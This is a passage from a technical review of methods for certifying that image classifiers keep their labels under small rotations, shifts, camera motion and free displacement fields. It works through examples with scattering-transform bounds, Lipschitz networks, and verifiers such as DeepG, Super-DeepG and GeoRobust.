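Brau and colleagues give the same formula, M/(√2 L), as the certified radius of a complete classifier, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the map from pixels to scores. For a linear head, L is the spectral norm of the weight matrix. Since ‖w_c − w_j‖ is at most √2 L, the formula with L never gives a larger radius than ρ(f). *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps more detail about individual classes by treating each rival class as a separate two-class problem and taking the smallest radius.

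A deep head can make the condition very strict. Three layers, each with a spectral norm of 3, together have a Lipschitz constant of at most 27. If 27 is the only available bound, a margin of 1.5 guarantees the label only while the features move by less than 0.04.

### A rotation by 5 degrees

Consider a 28-pixel digit, a window of 2^J = 8 pixels and paths of length up to 2, so that m = 3. The pixel is the unit of length. Within 14 pixels of the centre, a 5-degree rotation moves points by at most 1.22 pixels, which gives a displacement term of 1.22/8 ≈ 0.15. The gradient is 0.087. Arrows on opposite sides of the circle differ by up to 2.44 pixels, which is 28 times the gradient, so the gradient term is 0.087 × log 28 ≈ 0.29. The second derivative is zero, and therefore

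K(τ) ≈ 0.44 and C m ‖f‖ K(τ) ≈ 1.33 C ‖f‖.

For comparison, there is a limit on how far the features can move at all. If the picture and the averaging window have no negative values, neither do the scattering features. Two vectors a and b without negative entries have a non-negative inner product, so

‖a − b‖² ≤ ‖a‖² + ‖b‖².

Rotation leaves the picture's norm unchanged and the transform does not increase it, so both feature vectors have norm at most ‖f‖. The distance between them is therefore at most √2 ‖f‖ ≈ 1.41 ‖f‖. Once C exceeds about 1.06, the theorem's bound is above this limit and gives no additional information.

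The value 0.44 leaves out the corners of the image, which are almost 20 pixels from the centre. Including them raises K to 0.54. The field must also level off smoothly outside the image. If it does so over a ring 3 pixels wide just outside the corners, the longest arrow is then 1.86 pixels, the bend adds a second derivative of about 0.03 per pixel, and K rises to 0.59. Measuring lengths in units of 8 pixels and widening the ring to 10 pixels lowers K to about 0.50. With that value, the bound rules nothing out once C exceeds 0.94.

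Mallat gives no value for C, but small shifts show how large it must be. For m = 1, the only feature is the local average f ⋆ φ_J. Let f be a wide patch of waves with frequency ω, and shift it by a small distance c along the direction of oscillation. The shift changes the patch by about c|ω| times its norm, and the window multiplies that change by |φ̂(2^J ω)|. The theorem allows a change of at most C·c/2^J times the norm. Hence C must be at least the largest value of

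|η| |φ̂(η)|, where η = 2^J ω.

For a Gaussian window with a standard deviation of 2^J pixels, the largest value is e^(−1/2) ≈ 0.61. For the window of Mallat's cubic-spline wavelet, which passes frequencies almost up to 2π/2^J, it is about 5.2.

With the spline filters, the bound for the 5-degree rotation is therefore at least 1.33 × 5.2 ≈ 6.9 times the norm of the picture. This is about five times the largest possible distance, so the theorem cannot certify this rotation for any digit, however large its margin. Without the factor m, the bound would still be 2.3 times the norm. Even with the smallest C that these filters allow, the bound drops below √2 ‖f‖ only for rotations of less than about 1 degree.

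A Gaussian window allows larger deformations, but the margin still limits the certificate to very small rotations. Suppose the picture has norm 9 and ρ is 0.4, as for the 7 above. If C had its smallest possible value, 0.61, the condition would require K(τ) < 0.024, which corresponds to a rotation of about a quarter of a degree. The true C must also cover stretching and rotation at every scale, so it is probably larger.

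### Sampling, borders and preprocessing

Even a known value of C would give a certificate only for continuous pictures. Let g again be the picture that the software produces after the warp, including its interpolation and border fill. Since the features of g and L_τ f differ by at most ‖L_τ f − g‖, the condition for a working classifier is

C m ‖f‖ K(τ) + ‖L_τ f − g‖ < ρ(f).

The second term alone can exceed the budget for both terms. In the example with norm 9 and ρ = 0.4, that budget is 4.4% of the norm. A half-pixel shift with bilinear interpolation reduces the amplitude of stripes by 7.6% if their period is 8 pixels and by 29% if it is 4 pixels.

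Border fill has a similar effect on photographs. When a square picture rotates by 5 degrees around its centre, about 4% of the frame lies outside the original border. If the software fills these wedges with black and the scene continues there at the same typical brightness, the pixel distance between L_τ f and g is about √0.04 = 20% of the norm. A nonexpansive representation may preserve this entire distance.

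The filters in a program also differ from those in the theorem. Their squared responses may not sum to exactly 1 at every frequency, in which case the transform can be slightly expansive. *Lipschitz Properties for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2017) computes Lipschitz constants from a Bessel bound for each layer. For a wavelet layer, this bound is the maximum over all frequencies of the sum of squared filter responses. If the bound is 1.1 at each of three stages, distances grow by a factor of at most √(1.1³) ≈ 1.15. This correction is easy to make, unlike finding C.

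Subsampling rescales the margin. If software stores one value for every 8 × 8 block of a smooth feature map, the norm of the stored vector is about 1/8 of the norm of the continuous map. A value of ρ computed from stored features must therefore be multiplied by 8 before it is compared with the theorem. The factor of 8 is exact only if the averaging has removed every frequency that the coarser grid cannot represent.

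Many training pipelines standardise each feature by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. Subtracting the mean does not affect distances between feature vectors, but dividing by a standard deviation of 0.01 multiplies every change in that feature by 100. For a linear head, ρ must be computed with each weight divided by the standard deviation of its feature. For a network head, L has to include the largest of these scaling factors. Taking logarithms of the features is worse, because the slope of the logarithm has no upper limit near zero. Rescaling each feature vector to length 1 can stretch distances by a factor of up to one over the smallest norm of those vectors.

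### Large weights and unseen images

Scaling all the weights of a linear head up or down leaves ρ unchanged. What limits ρ is how far apart the representation keeps the classes. Let f and h be two images with different predicted labels. The classifier assigns one label to every point within ρ(f) of Φ(f) and another to every point within ρ(h) of Φ(h), so the two balls cannot overlap. For a nonexpansive Φ, this gives

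ρ(f) + ρ(h) ≤ ‖Φ(f) − Φ(h)‖ ≤ ‖f − h‖.

Suppose a 7 and a 1 are 6 apart in pixel distance, but averaging over a wide window leaves their features only 0.6 apart. A linear head can give both images a margin of 1.5 only if ‖w₇ − w₁‖ is at least 3/0.6 = 5. Neither image's ρ can then exceed 0.3. A wider window may therefore reduce ρ by more than it improves stability.

The margin is also specific to an image. One pass through the classifier is enough to compute ρ(f), but no theorem about Φ gives a lower bound for the next image. Before deployment, a developer can only estimate how often the margin will be large enough for a certificate. If 780 of 1,000 randomly chosen test images have a correct label and a certificate, the estimate is 78%, with a standard error of 1.3 percentage points. This estimate applies to new images only if they come from the same source as the test set.

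### A certificate from displacement alone

There is a way to obtain numbers without knowing C. Suppose that a classifier has a certified radius r for an image, meaning that no change of ℓ2 norm below r alters the label. The smoothness inequality bounds the change caused by a warp by 2 ‖τ‖∞ ‖∇f‖. The label is therefore safe for every warp with ‖∇τ‖∞ ≤ 1/2 and

‖τ‖∞ < r / (2 ‖∇f‖).

*Deformation Stability of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks on Sobolev Spaces* (Koller, Großmann and colleagues, 2018) proves a feature bound of this form for images with two square-integrable derivatives. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* states the bound with the constant 2 for images with one such derivative. Koller and colleagues also proved that for every image of finite norm and any tolerance, there is a displacement limit below which the features move by less than that tolerance. Their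 theorem gives no formula for the limit, so it cannot supply a certificate.

For example, suppose r = 1.5 and ‖∇f‖ = 6, which is the slope norm of a digit whose outline is 72 pixels long and whose brightness rises evenly from 0 to 1 over a width of 2 pixels. The certificate then covers all displacements below 1.5/12 = 0.125 pixel. The condition on the displacement's gradient excludes almost nothing at this size, since a ripple 0.125 pixel high satisfies it for any period above 1.6 pixels. Rotating the 28-pixel image by 0.36 degrees moves its corners by 0.125 pixel, so this is the largest rotation covered.

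Shifts and rotations preserve areas, so the factor 2 in the inequality becomes 1 and the limits double to 0.25 pixel and 0.72 degrees. Points near the centre of a rotation move less than the corners, so a bound that multiplies the slope at each point by the displacement there would allow somewhat larger angles.

For a single family such as rotations, a developer can also repeat the certificate at several angles. If the label, radius and slope norm were the same at every angle, seven evaluations, each covering 0.72 degrees on either side, would cover all rotations from −5 to 5 degrees. In practice, the radius would vary with the angle, and an evaluation with a small margin would cover less. The method does not extend to all smooth displacement fields, because they vary in far too many independent ways to cover with a list of examples.

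The same certificate works for a scattering transform with a linear head. The transform is nonexpansive, so ρ(f) is a valid pixel radius without the value of C or the deformation-stability theorem. The final averaging also gives a tighter bound for shifts. With the Gaussian window of 8 pixels from the earlier disc example, a shift by t pixels moves the features by at most 0.27t‖f‖. For a digit of norm 9 this is about 2.4t, compared with 6t from the smoothness inequality. A radius of 1.5 would then cover shifts of up to 0.6 pixel instead of 0.25. This comparison assumes that both classifiers have the same radius, but averaging may give the scattering classifier a smaller one.

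Kernel features also have a deformation bound with computable constants, but for this digit it is weaker than the smoothness inequality. With the constants given earlier, a 1-degree rotation moves the features by at most 0.74 times the norm of the image, or 6.7. The smoothness inequality gives 0.35 × 2 × 6 ≈ 4.1, even with the factor 2. Both bounds apply to the same nonexpansive features, so a certificate could use the smaller one. The kernel bound is more useful for images with very steep edges because it does not contain ‖∇f‖.

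### Networks with a known Lipschitz constant

The displacement certificate requires a classifier with a known and reasonably large pixel radius, which ordinary training does not provide. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a pixel distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24.

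The review describes three ways to build such networks, usually from orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

- Regularisation adds a penalty on ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the training objective, which pushes each weight matrix W towards an orthogonal one. The penalty competes with classification accuracy, so the final matrices are only approximately orthogonal.
- Parameterisation computes each weight matrix from freely adjustable numbers with a formula that always gives an orthogonal result. For instance, the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ is orthogonal for every square matrix θ.
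- Manifold optimisation starts with orthogonal matrices and changes the update rule of the training procedure so that every step ends at another orthogonal matrix.

Hu and colleagues use the third method in LipNeXt, a network with one to two billion parameters. It avoids ordinary convolutions because few preserve distances. On a single channel with circular padding, where pixels shifted off the right edge re-enter on the left, a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes channels with an orthogonal matrix and shifts some channels by one position. These operations, together with a nonlinearity based on the absolute value, resemble the scattering transform. However, LipNeXt learns its matrices from labelled images and has no theorem about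 how its filters respond to stretching.

Nonexpansive layers alone do not produce useful certificates, because the margins can be tiny. Training has to enlarge them as well. One option is a penalty of

max(√2 L ε − M, 0),

which vanishes once an image has a certified radius of ε. A fixed Lipschitz constant makes this effective, since the network can no longer enlarge its margins by scaling up its weights. Extra data also helps. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set added about 5% to certified accuracy.

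Even so, the radii cover only very small displacements. If the CIFAR-10 image above had a slope norm of 6, its radius of 0.24 would cover displacements of up to 0.02 pixel. On ImageNet, LipNeXt improves certified accuracy over earlier Lipschitz-constrained networks by up to 8% at a radius of 1. For a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels with a typical slope of 0.05 per pixel in each channel, ‖∇f‖ ≈ 19, and a radius of 1 covers displacements of up to 0.026 pixel. Both slope norms are illustrative. A sharper photograph would have a larger slope norm, so the same radius would cover a smaller displacement.

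The standard attention layer in transformers has no finite Lipschitz constant. Several modified versions do, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

A certificate can also be wrong if the program that computes it has errors. The review describes a formal check that found serious errors in the reference code for one well-known method. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, but attacks within that radius changed the labels of more images than the certificates allowed. A common source of error is the power method, which estimates a matrix's spectral norm iteratively and approaches the true value from below. Stopping it early makes the estimated Lipschitz constant too small and the certified radius too large. The same risk arises when estimating L for scattering classifiers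 with a network head.

### Why no scattering certificate is available

No published certificate for a trained image classifier seems to use a scattering or kernel deformation bound with explicit constants. The closest work uses such bounds for other purposes. *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) turns the kernel bound into a training penalty. By this bound, if a warp changes a score s by a large amount, the score's function-space norm ‖s‖ must be large. Training can therefore search for such warps and penalise the changes they cause. This gives a lower bound on the norm, but a certificate needs an upper bound, so a small penalty after training does not rule out a warp that the search missed.

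*Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (2026) covers a complete classifier, consisting of a scattering transform and a linear classifier. For images of limited norm, it bounds how much the output can change when the filter parameters change slightly. The bound does not cover warping of the image.

Proponents of scattering can reply that the theorem was never meant to supply certificates. *The Stability Landscape in Wave-Packet Scattering* describes deformation stability as a guiding principle in the transform's design, and *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) presents it as a hypothesis about what good image classifiers have in common. For these purposes, the value of C matters less than the quantities it multiplies. The bound has no factor for the image's frequency, which favours filters whose bands widen with frequency, and its displacement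 term shows how a wider averaging window helps. A designer can act on both without computing C.

Built-in stability should also reduce the amount of training data needed. If the representation already treats a digit and its slightly warped copies alike, the classifier does not have to learn this from examples. Bietti and Mairal connect stability to data requirements through the function-space norm, which appears both in their stability bound and in bounds on the error for new images. They claim only that stability "may lead to improved sample complexity".

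*Parametric Scattering Networks* (2021) offers some evidence on CIFAR-10. The experiments compare a standard set of wavelet filters with a randomly initialised set, each followed by a linear classifier. One version trains only the classifier, and the other trains the filters as well.

| Training images | Fixed, standard | Fixed, random | Trained, standard start | Trained, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
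| 100 | 36.0% | 29.8% | 37.8% | 34.8% |
| 500 | 48.1% | 41.9% | 52.7% | 49.6% |
| 1,000 | 53.3% | 46.3% | 57.4% | 55.7% |
| All | 65.6% | 57.7% | 69.6% | 69.4% |

For trained filters, the standard initialization gives an advantage of 3.0 percentage points with 100 images but only 0.2 points with the full training set, as one would expect if a good initial design replaces some of the information in the data. For fixed filters, the advantage persists at every training-set size and is largest with all the data, at 7.9 points, so the standard filters also have benefits that more examples cannot make up for. The comparison does not isolate deformation stability as the cause, because the two sets of filters may also differ in how completely they cover the frequencies and orientations in a photograph.

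## Certificates computed by verifying the trained network

A verifier can work directly with one image, one range of warps and the trained weights, without a bound on features. Rotating the handwritten 7 through every angle from −5 to 5 degrees traces a curve of images, one for each angle. The verifier encloses this curve in a larger, simpler set and bounds the network's scores over that set. If the bounds show that "7" scores highest everywhere in the set, no rotation in the range changes the label. If the bounds are inconclusive, the image gets no certificate. It may still be robust, because the set also contains images that no rotation produces.

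Verifiers for pixel noise use a box as the enclosing set, in which every pixel varies independently by up to ε. For rotations, this box would have to be too large to be useful. A small rotation can change a pixel at the edge of a pen stroke by well over 0.5, and a box with ε = 0.5 around any image contains the uniform grey image. The boxes around two images with different labels would then both contain the grey image, so no classifier could have certificates for both. A useful enclosing set has to follow how each pixel changes with the angle.

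### One pixel under rotation

Most current methods build on DeepG, which Balunović and colleagues introduced in 2019. As Cohen and colleagues describe it, DeepG treats the value of each pixel in the rotated image as a function g(θ) of the angle, interpolation included. It then looks for two straight lines that enclose this function over the whole range:

aθ + b ≤ g(θ) ≤ a′θ + b′.

Suppose a pen stroke passes over a pixel as the angle θ grows from 0 to 6 degrees. The pixel brightens steadily from 0.2 at 0 degrees to 0.8 at 3 degrees, then darkens steadily to 0.5 at 6 degrees. DeepG first samples the pixel at 0, 2, 4 and 6 degrees, which gives values of 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. A linear-programming solver then considers all lines that lie on or below these samples and picks the one with the smallest average gap, which is 0.2 + 0.05θ. The best line on or above the samples is 0.5 + 0.05θ.

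The upper line is not yet a valid bound, because at 3 degrees it gives 0.65 while the pixel's value is 0.8. To correct it, DeepG bounds how quickly the gap between the line and the pixel value can change. The line rises by 0.05 per degree, and the pixel value changes by 0.2 per degree before the peak and by −0.1 after it, so the gap changes by at most 0.15 per degree.

Suppose the range is divided into three pieces, each 2 degrees wide. At the midpoints of 1, 3 and 5 degrees, the gap is 0.15, −0.15 and 0.15. No angle is more than 1 degree from a midpoint, so the gap cannot fall below −0.15 − 0.15 = −0.30 anywhere. Raising the line by 0.30 therefore makes it sound, meaning that it holds at every angle, not only at the samples. With 15 pieces, a shift of 0.18 is enough, and the smallest shift that works is 0.15. DeepG gets close to the smallest shift by repeatedly halving whichever piece has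 the lowest bound, until the remaining error is below a chosen tolerance. It uses the same method for the lower line, which needs no shift in this example with 15 pieces.

The two sound lines are 0.48 apart, whereas the tightest constant bounds, 0.2 and 0.8, are 0.6 apart. Splitting the angle range tightens the bounds much more. The pixel value is linear in the angle from 0 to 3 degrees and again from 3 to 6 degrees, so bounding each half separately leaves no gap between the lines. Real pixel values still curve within a short range because the sampled point follows an arc, but they curve less as the range shrinks.

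Lines also preserve the fact that all pixels rotate by the same angle. Suppose two pixels have values 0.2 + 0.1θ and 0.5 + 0.1θ for angles from 0 to 3 degrees. Constant bounds give the intervals 0.2 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8, so the difference could be anything from 0 to 0.6. With the lines, the angle cancels and the difference is exactly 0.3. Many filters in a network compute such differences.

### From pixels to scores

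The verifier carries the linear bounds through the network one layer at a time. A linear layer combines them without adding error. A ReLU adds error when its input can be either negative or positive. For an input x between −0.5 and 0.5, for example, the verifier may replace the exact output with the region between 0 and 0.5x + 0.25. At the last layer, the verifier subtracts the upper bound on each other class's score from the lower bound on the correct class's score. The image has a certificate if every difference is positive.

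The errors from all the ReLUs accumulate, and over a wide range of angles, more ReLUs have inputs that could be either positive or negative. All verifiers of this type therefore split the range and prove each part separately. For example, rotations from −10 to 10 degrees become 20 ranges of 1 degree, and the image is certified for the full range only if all 20 proofs succeed.

### Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow. It solves a separate linear program for every pixel and refines every shift by repeated halving, and neither step suits a graphics processor. In April 2026, Cohen and colleagues at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA released a faster version called Super-DeepG.

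Super-DeepG replaces the solver with a direct calculation. The best lower line must touch at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up and shrink every gap. The program tries each sample as the point of contact. For the sample 0.2 at 0 degrees, the slopes to the other three samples are 0.2, 0.125 and 0.05 per degree. A line through this sample that stays below the others can have a slope of at most 0.05, and the largest permitted slope gives the smallest gaps. The program does this for every pixel at once and keeps the best candidate. Using more than ten samples does not noticeably improve the certified share.

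For the shift, Super-DeepG drops the repeated halving and uses one fixed grid. If L bounds the slope of the gap and ε is the tolerance, the number of pieces must be at least

L × (width of the range) / (2ε).

On MNIST, a slope bound of 29 per radian, a range of 1 degree and a tolerance of 0.001 give about 250 pieces, which the processor evaluates in one pass. The enclosure then becomes an extra first layer of the network, so existing verification software can handle the rest.

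With matched settings, Super-DeepG certified at least as many images as DeepG in every test. For MNIST and rotations up to 30 degrees, it certified 98% of images, which equals the network's accuracy on unrotated images, and took 0.40 seconds per image. For CIFAR-10 and rotations up to 10 degrees, it certified 65% and took 1.9 seconds per image. The network's accuracy on unrotated CIFAR-10 images was 74%. Each figure comes from the first 100 test images, so the standard error of the 65% is almost 5 percentage points. Robustness is undecided for the 9 CIFAR-10 images that the network classified correctly but Super-DeepG did not certify.

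The same program handles other families of warps with one or two parameters. On CIFAR-10, it certified 75% of images for scaling by up to 1% and 69% for shearing by up to 2%, with clean accuracies of 79% and 72%. On MNIST, it certified 98% for shifts of up to one pixel in each direction.

TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, is much harder. For rotations up to 5 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 18% of images in 3.7 seconds each, using ranges of 0.02 degrees. It certified 36% of images for 2% scaling and 48% for 2% shearing. The network had a clean accuracy of 59% and was not trained for geometric robustness.

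### Constant bounds and networks trained for them

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) bounded each pixel with two constants instead of lines. They used interval arithmetic to carry the bounds through the coordinate formulas, the interpolation and the network. The bounds are loose, so the method uses very narrow angle ranges to compensate. It is fast because the interpolation weights depend only on the rotation and the size of the image. The program computes the weights once per range, discards the zeros (typically more than 99% of them) and reuses the rest for any number of images.

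This speed makes it possible to verify during training. For each batch of images, the training procedure picks a random angle θ and minimises

κ · loss(scores at θ) + (1 − κ) · loss(worst-case scores between θ − ν and θ + ν).

The worst-case scores combine the lower bound for the correct class with the upper bounds for the other classes. The number κ sets the balance between ordinary accuracy and certifiability, and ν is the half-width of the small range. Penalising every range for every image would be too slow, but the random angles cover the whole interval over many batches.

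Cohen and colleagues ran the interval method and their own method on two kinds of CIFAR-10 network, for rotations up to 10 degrees. Balunović and colleagues had trained one kind against adversarial pixel noise with added geometric variation. The other kind was trained with Yang and colleagues' procedure.

| Network | Verifier | Width of each range | Certified | Clean accuracy | Seconds per image |
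|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained against noise | DeepG | 1° | 65% | 74% | 2,390 |
| Trained against noise | Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 74% | 1.9 |
| Trained against noise | Interval method | 0.00002° | 23% | 74% | 44 |
| Trained for intervals | Interval method | 0.0002° | 63.2% | 80.5% | 1.04 |
| Trained for intervals | Super-DeepG | 0.0125° | 63.1% | 80.5% | 0.97 |

The rows for the noise-trained network use 100 images and the others use 10,000. On the same 100 images, the interval-trained network also reaches 65%. Super-DeepG's speedup over DeepG comes partly from hardware, because DeepG ran on an older CPU and Super-DeepG on a GPU. Yang and colleagues measured 78 seconds per image for DeepG on different hardware, at the same 65%.

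On the noise-trained network, ranges ten times narrower still certified 23%, while the time rose to 443 seconds. This plateau is surprising because, in exact arithmetic, the interval bounds converge to the network's scores at a single angle as the range shrinks, so sufficiently narrow ranges should certify every image whose margin stays positive. Since Super-DeepG certified 65% on the same network, the limit may come from the implementation, such as rounding, rather than from interval arithmetic itself. Cohen and colleagues do not identify the cause.

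Training for certification can reduce accuracy on harder data. On Tiny ImageNet with rotations up to 5 degrees, Yang and colleagues' best network has a certified accuracy of 17.4% and a clean accuracy of 32.2%. Super-DeepG obtains a similar certified accuracy, 18%, for a network with a clean accuracy of 59%.

The benefit was clearer in a steering task, where a network predicts the steering angle from a road photograph that may be rotated by up to 2 degrees. For an ordinarily trained network, the proven range of predictions covered all 180 degrees of possible output. Training with interval bounds narrowed this range to an average width of 5.4 degrees and slightly reduced the ordinary prediction error, from 6.1 to 5.4 degrees.

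Splitting requires a lot of computation when several transformations are combined, because the numbers of ranges multiply. Twenty ranges for each of four parameters make 160,000 combinations. Yang and colleagues still certified 92.6% of MNIST images for a combination of 5% scaling, 5-degree rotation and small changes in contrast and brightness. DeepG certified 34% on a noise-trained network. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues had to reduce the limits to 1% scaling and 1-degree rotation, and certified 42%.

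### Piecewise-linear bounds and camera motion

In the earlier example, a single line that bounds the pixel value from above must be at least as high as the peak at 3 degrees, which leaves a wide gap on both sides. The smaller of the two lines 0.2 + 0.2θ and 1.1 − 0.1θ equals the pixel value at every angle. Batten and colleagues introduced bounds of this kind in 2024, using the smallest of several lines as the upper bound and the largest of several others as the lower bound. The lower bound is convex, so it cannot match the shape of a peak, and in this example it is no better than a single line.

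Keeping several lines requires a verifier that does more computation. Batten and colleagues use a mixed-integer solver, which treats each ReLU as a switch and searches over the settings, so it scales poorly to large networks. For MNIST rotations up to 30 degrees, split into ranges of 6 degrees, they report a certification rate of 91% at 28.3 seconds per image. Super-DeepG reached 86% in 1.1 seconds with the same ranges and 98% in 0.40 seconds with ranges of 1 degree. In this test, using smaller ranges raised the rate more than improving the bounds inside each range.

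Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended the piecewise-linear method to movements of the camera. When a camera views a flat surface such as a road sign from two positions, a homography maps one picture onto the other. It sends the point (x, y) to

((h₁₁x + h₁₂y + h₁₃)/D, (h₂₁x + h₂₂y + h₂₃)/D), with D = h₃₁x + h₃₂y + h₃₃.

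Rotations, shifts and shears have a constant D. When D varies across the picture, the far side of a sign shrinks relative to the near side. The method assumes that the scene is flat, that nothing blocks the view and that lens distortion is known. However, a camera that turns without changing position produces a homography for any scene, flat or not.

For a sideways turn (yaw) by an angle ψ, a pixel at a horizontal angle α from the camera's axis comes from a point in the original picture at a horizontal position of F tan(ψ + α) from the centre, where F is the focal length in pixels. The tangent's slope is unbounded near 90 degrees, so the method requires a proof that ψ + α stays well away from 90 degrees. In the experiments, this would become a problem only for turns of at least 72 degrees, and the tested turns went up to 20 degrees.

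For turns between 0 and 5 degrees, Durand and colleagues certified 61% of MNIST images for roll, an ordinary rotation of the picture, 25% for yaw, and 5% for pitch, where the camera tilts up or down. On CIFAR-10 the figures were 69%, 7% and 10%. On German traffic signs the method certified no images, partly because many runs exceeded the time limit.

These turns can shift an image considerably. If the outermost pixels of a 28-pixel digit lie 18 degrees off the camera's axis, which fits the 72-degree limit, the focal length is about 42 pixels. A yaw of 5 degrees then moves the centre of the digit by 42 × tan 5° ≈ 3.7 pixels, far more than a 5-degree rotation moves even the corners. For a yaw of 1 degree, which moves the centre about 0.7 pixel, the certified share on MNIST was 76%.

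Durand and colleagues conclude that the networks can be highly vulnerable to camera motion, but a missing certificate does not establish vulnerability. Their solver is exact for the set of images it receives, but that set includes images that no camera movement produces. They also enclosed each range of angles as a whole instead of dividing it into narrower ranges. On CIFAR-10, for a yaw of up to 2.5 degrees, the method certified 34% of images when the gap at the border was filled with black and 42% when it was filled with a reflection of the picture.

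They also tested a network that decides whether a runway is visible, trained without any robustness objective. They certified its predictions on 16% of test images for camera movements of up to 10 centimetres, and on 1% for camera rotations of up to 1 degree.

### Several objects in one scene

All these methods warp the picture as a whole. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, let each object move separately. They store every object as its own picture Y with a mask m, which is 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere. With one object in front of a background Y₀, the scene is

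m · Y + (1 − m) · Y₀.

Rotating or shifting the object makes the pixel values of both m and Y uncertain. DeepG's lines bound each of them, and the formula combines these into bounds on the finished picture. With more objects, the step repeats from back to front. The transformations can also depend on each other, as in a test system where a pendulum has two linked arms and the position of the lower arm depends on the angle of the upper one.

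The masks allow a moving object to cover and uncover the background, which a single displacement field cannot represent. But the method requires an image of what lies behind each object, which a simulator can supply and a single photograph cannot. Estornell and colleagues apply the bounds to networks that steer a simulated system, and they track the resulting uncertainty over several time steps. The image bounds would work equally well as input to a verifier for a classifier.

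### Free displacement fields

A rotation has one parameter, but a general displacement field on a 28 × 28 image has 1,568, two for each pixel. Splitting each of them into ranges is infeasible, so Ruoss and colleagues compute exact bounds for each pixel separately, assuming it moves by at most δ.

Between four neighbouring pixels, bilinear interpolation has the form A + Bv + Cw + Dvw, where v and w are the horizontal and vertical positions. The largest and smallest values of such a function over a region occur on the region's boundary. If δ limits the movement along each axis, the pixel can reach any point in a square. The pixel grid cuts this square into pieces, and checking the corners of those pieces is enough to find the largest and smallest values. For a grey image, the resulting box is exact, meaning that every image inside it is a warped copy of the original under some field that moves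 each pixel by at most δ.

Most of these fields are rough. To exclude the rough ones, Ruoss and colleagues require the flow, which is the largest difference between neighbouring displacements, to be at most γ. The box doesn't include the displacements, so this limit can't be applied to it. The researchers therefore also bound each pixel value from below and above by linear functions of its displacement.

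A simplified version of their example shows the effect. Suppose that the label is safe if x₁ − x₀ > 0.125, where x₀ and x₁ are two neighbouring pixel values. Let v and w be their horizontal displacements, each between −0.5 and 0.5, with the bounds

x₀ ≤ 0.125 + 0.25v and x₁ ≥ 0.5 + 0.5w.

If the two displacements are independent, the worst case is v = 0.5 and w = −0.5. The bound on the difference is then 0.25 − 0.25 = 0, so the proof fails. If v and w may differ by at most 0.25, the worst case is v = −0.25 and w = −0.5. The bound rises to 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875, so the proof succeeds.

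Ruoss and colleagues tested several networks on 100 images per dataset, using a mixed-integer solver with a limit of 5 minutes per image. The table gives the share of images certified for a small CIFAR-10 network they had trained to be provably robust.

| Largest displacement δ along each axis, in pixels | No limit on γ | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.01 | γ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 47% | 56% | 70% | 71% |
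| 0.4 | 38% | 46% | 67% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 47% | 53% | 53% |

All the displacements are below one pixel. At the smoothest setting, γ = 0.001, the field is close to a uniform shift, because two pixels at opposite ends of a 32-pixel row differ in displacement by at most 0.031 pixel along each axis. Without a smoothness limit, the share of images certified for a robustly trained MNIST network fell from 91% to 5% as the displacement limit δ rose from 0.3 to 0.9.

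Ruoss and colleagues recommend specialised methods such as DeepG for rotations, because rotations need values of δ and γ that their own method cannot certify. Displacement appears to be the main obstacle. A 5-degree rotation has a flow of only 0.087, but it moves the corner pixels of a digit image by about 1.2 pixels along each axis. A displacement of 0.4 pixel corresponds to a rotation of about 1.7 degrees.

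Within its small range, however, the method covers warps that Mallat's theorem excludes, such as jitter that moves each pixel independently by 0.3 pixel. With δ = 0.3 and no smoothness limit, which allows this jitter, Ruoss and colleagues certified 97% of images on a small MNIST network trained against adversarial noise.

### GeoRobust and the missing slope bound

For large ImageNet networks, bounding the outputs of every layer is usually too slow or gives bounds that are too loose. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) presents GeoRobust, a method that needs only the network's outputs. It searches the range of angles, shifts and scalings for the combination with the smallest margin, where a negative margin means a wrong label. It evaluates the margin at the centre of a box of parameters, divides the box into thirds and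 continues with the boxes that look most promising.

Wang and colleagues describe the results as verification with provable guarantees. If the margin changes continuously with the parameters, the search does converge to the true minimum. A certificate, however, requires a proven lower bound after a finite number of evaluations. GeoRobust computes

(smallest margin found) − K̂ × (size of the box around it),

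where K̂ is the steepest slope between the points evaluated so far. It counts an image as verified if this number is positive.

The formula would give a valid bound inside that box if K̂ were at least the true Lipschitz constant of the margin. But the slope between two sampled points cannot exceed the true constant and is often smaller. Suppose GeoRobust searches angles from −9 to 9 degrees and evaluates the even angles, finding a margin of 1 at each. All the observed slopes are zero, so the estimated lower bound is 1. The margin could still fall from 1 at 2.5 degrees to −1 at 3 degrees and return to 1 at 3.5 degrees. GeoRobust would then report the image as verified even though a 3-degree rotation changes its label.

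Wang and colleagues state that their bound holds only if the search has already found the box that contains the minimum. The computation cannot confirm this without a known Lipschitz constant, and even if the search has found the right box, K̂ may be too small. They prove that the warping step has bounded derivatives. A proven Lipschitz constant for the network would complete the argument, but the available constants for deep networks are usually so large that the bound would be useless. GeoRobust's "verified" figures are therefore estimates, not certified accuracies in the strict sense. Cohen and colleagues exclude a later search method, based on Hölder optimisation, from their comparison because they consider it unsound, but they do not discuss GeoRobust.

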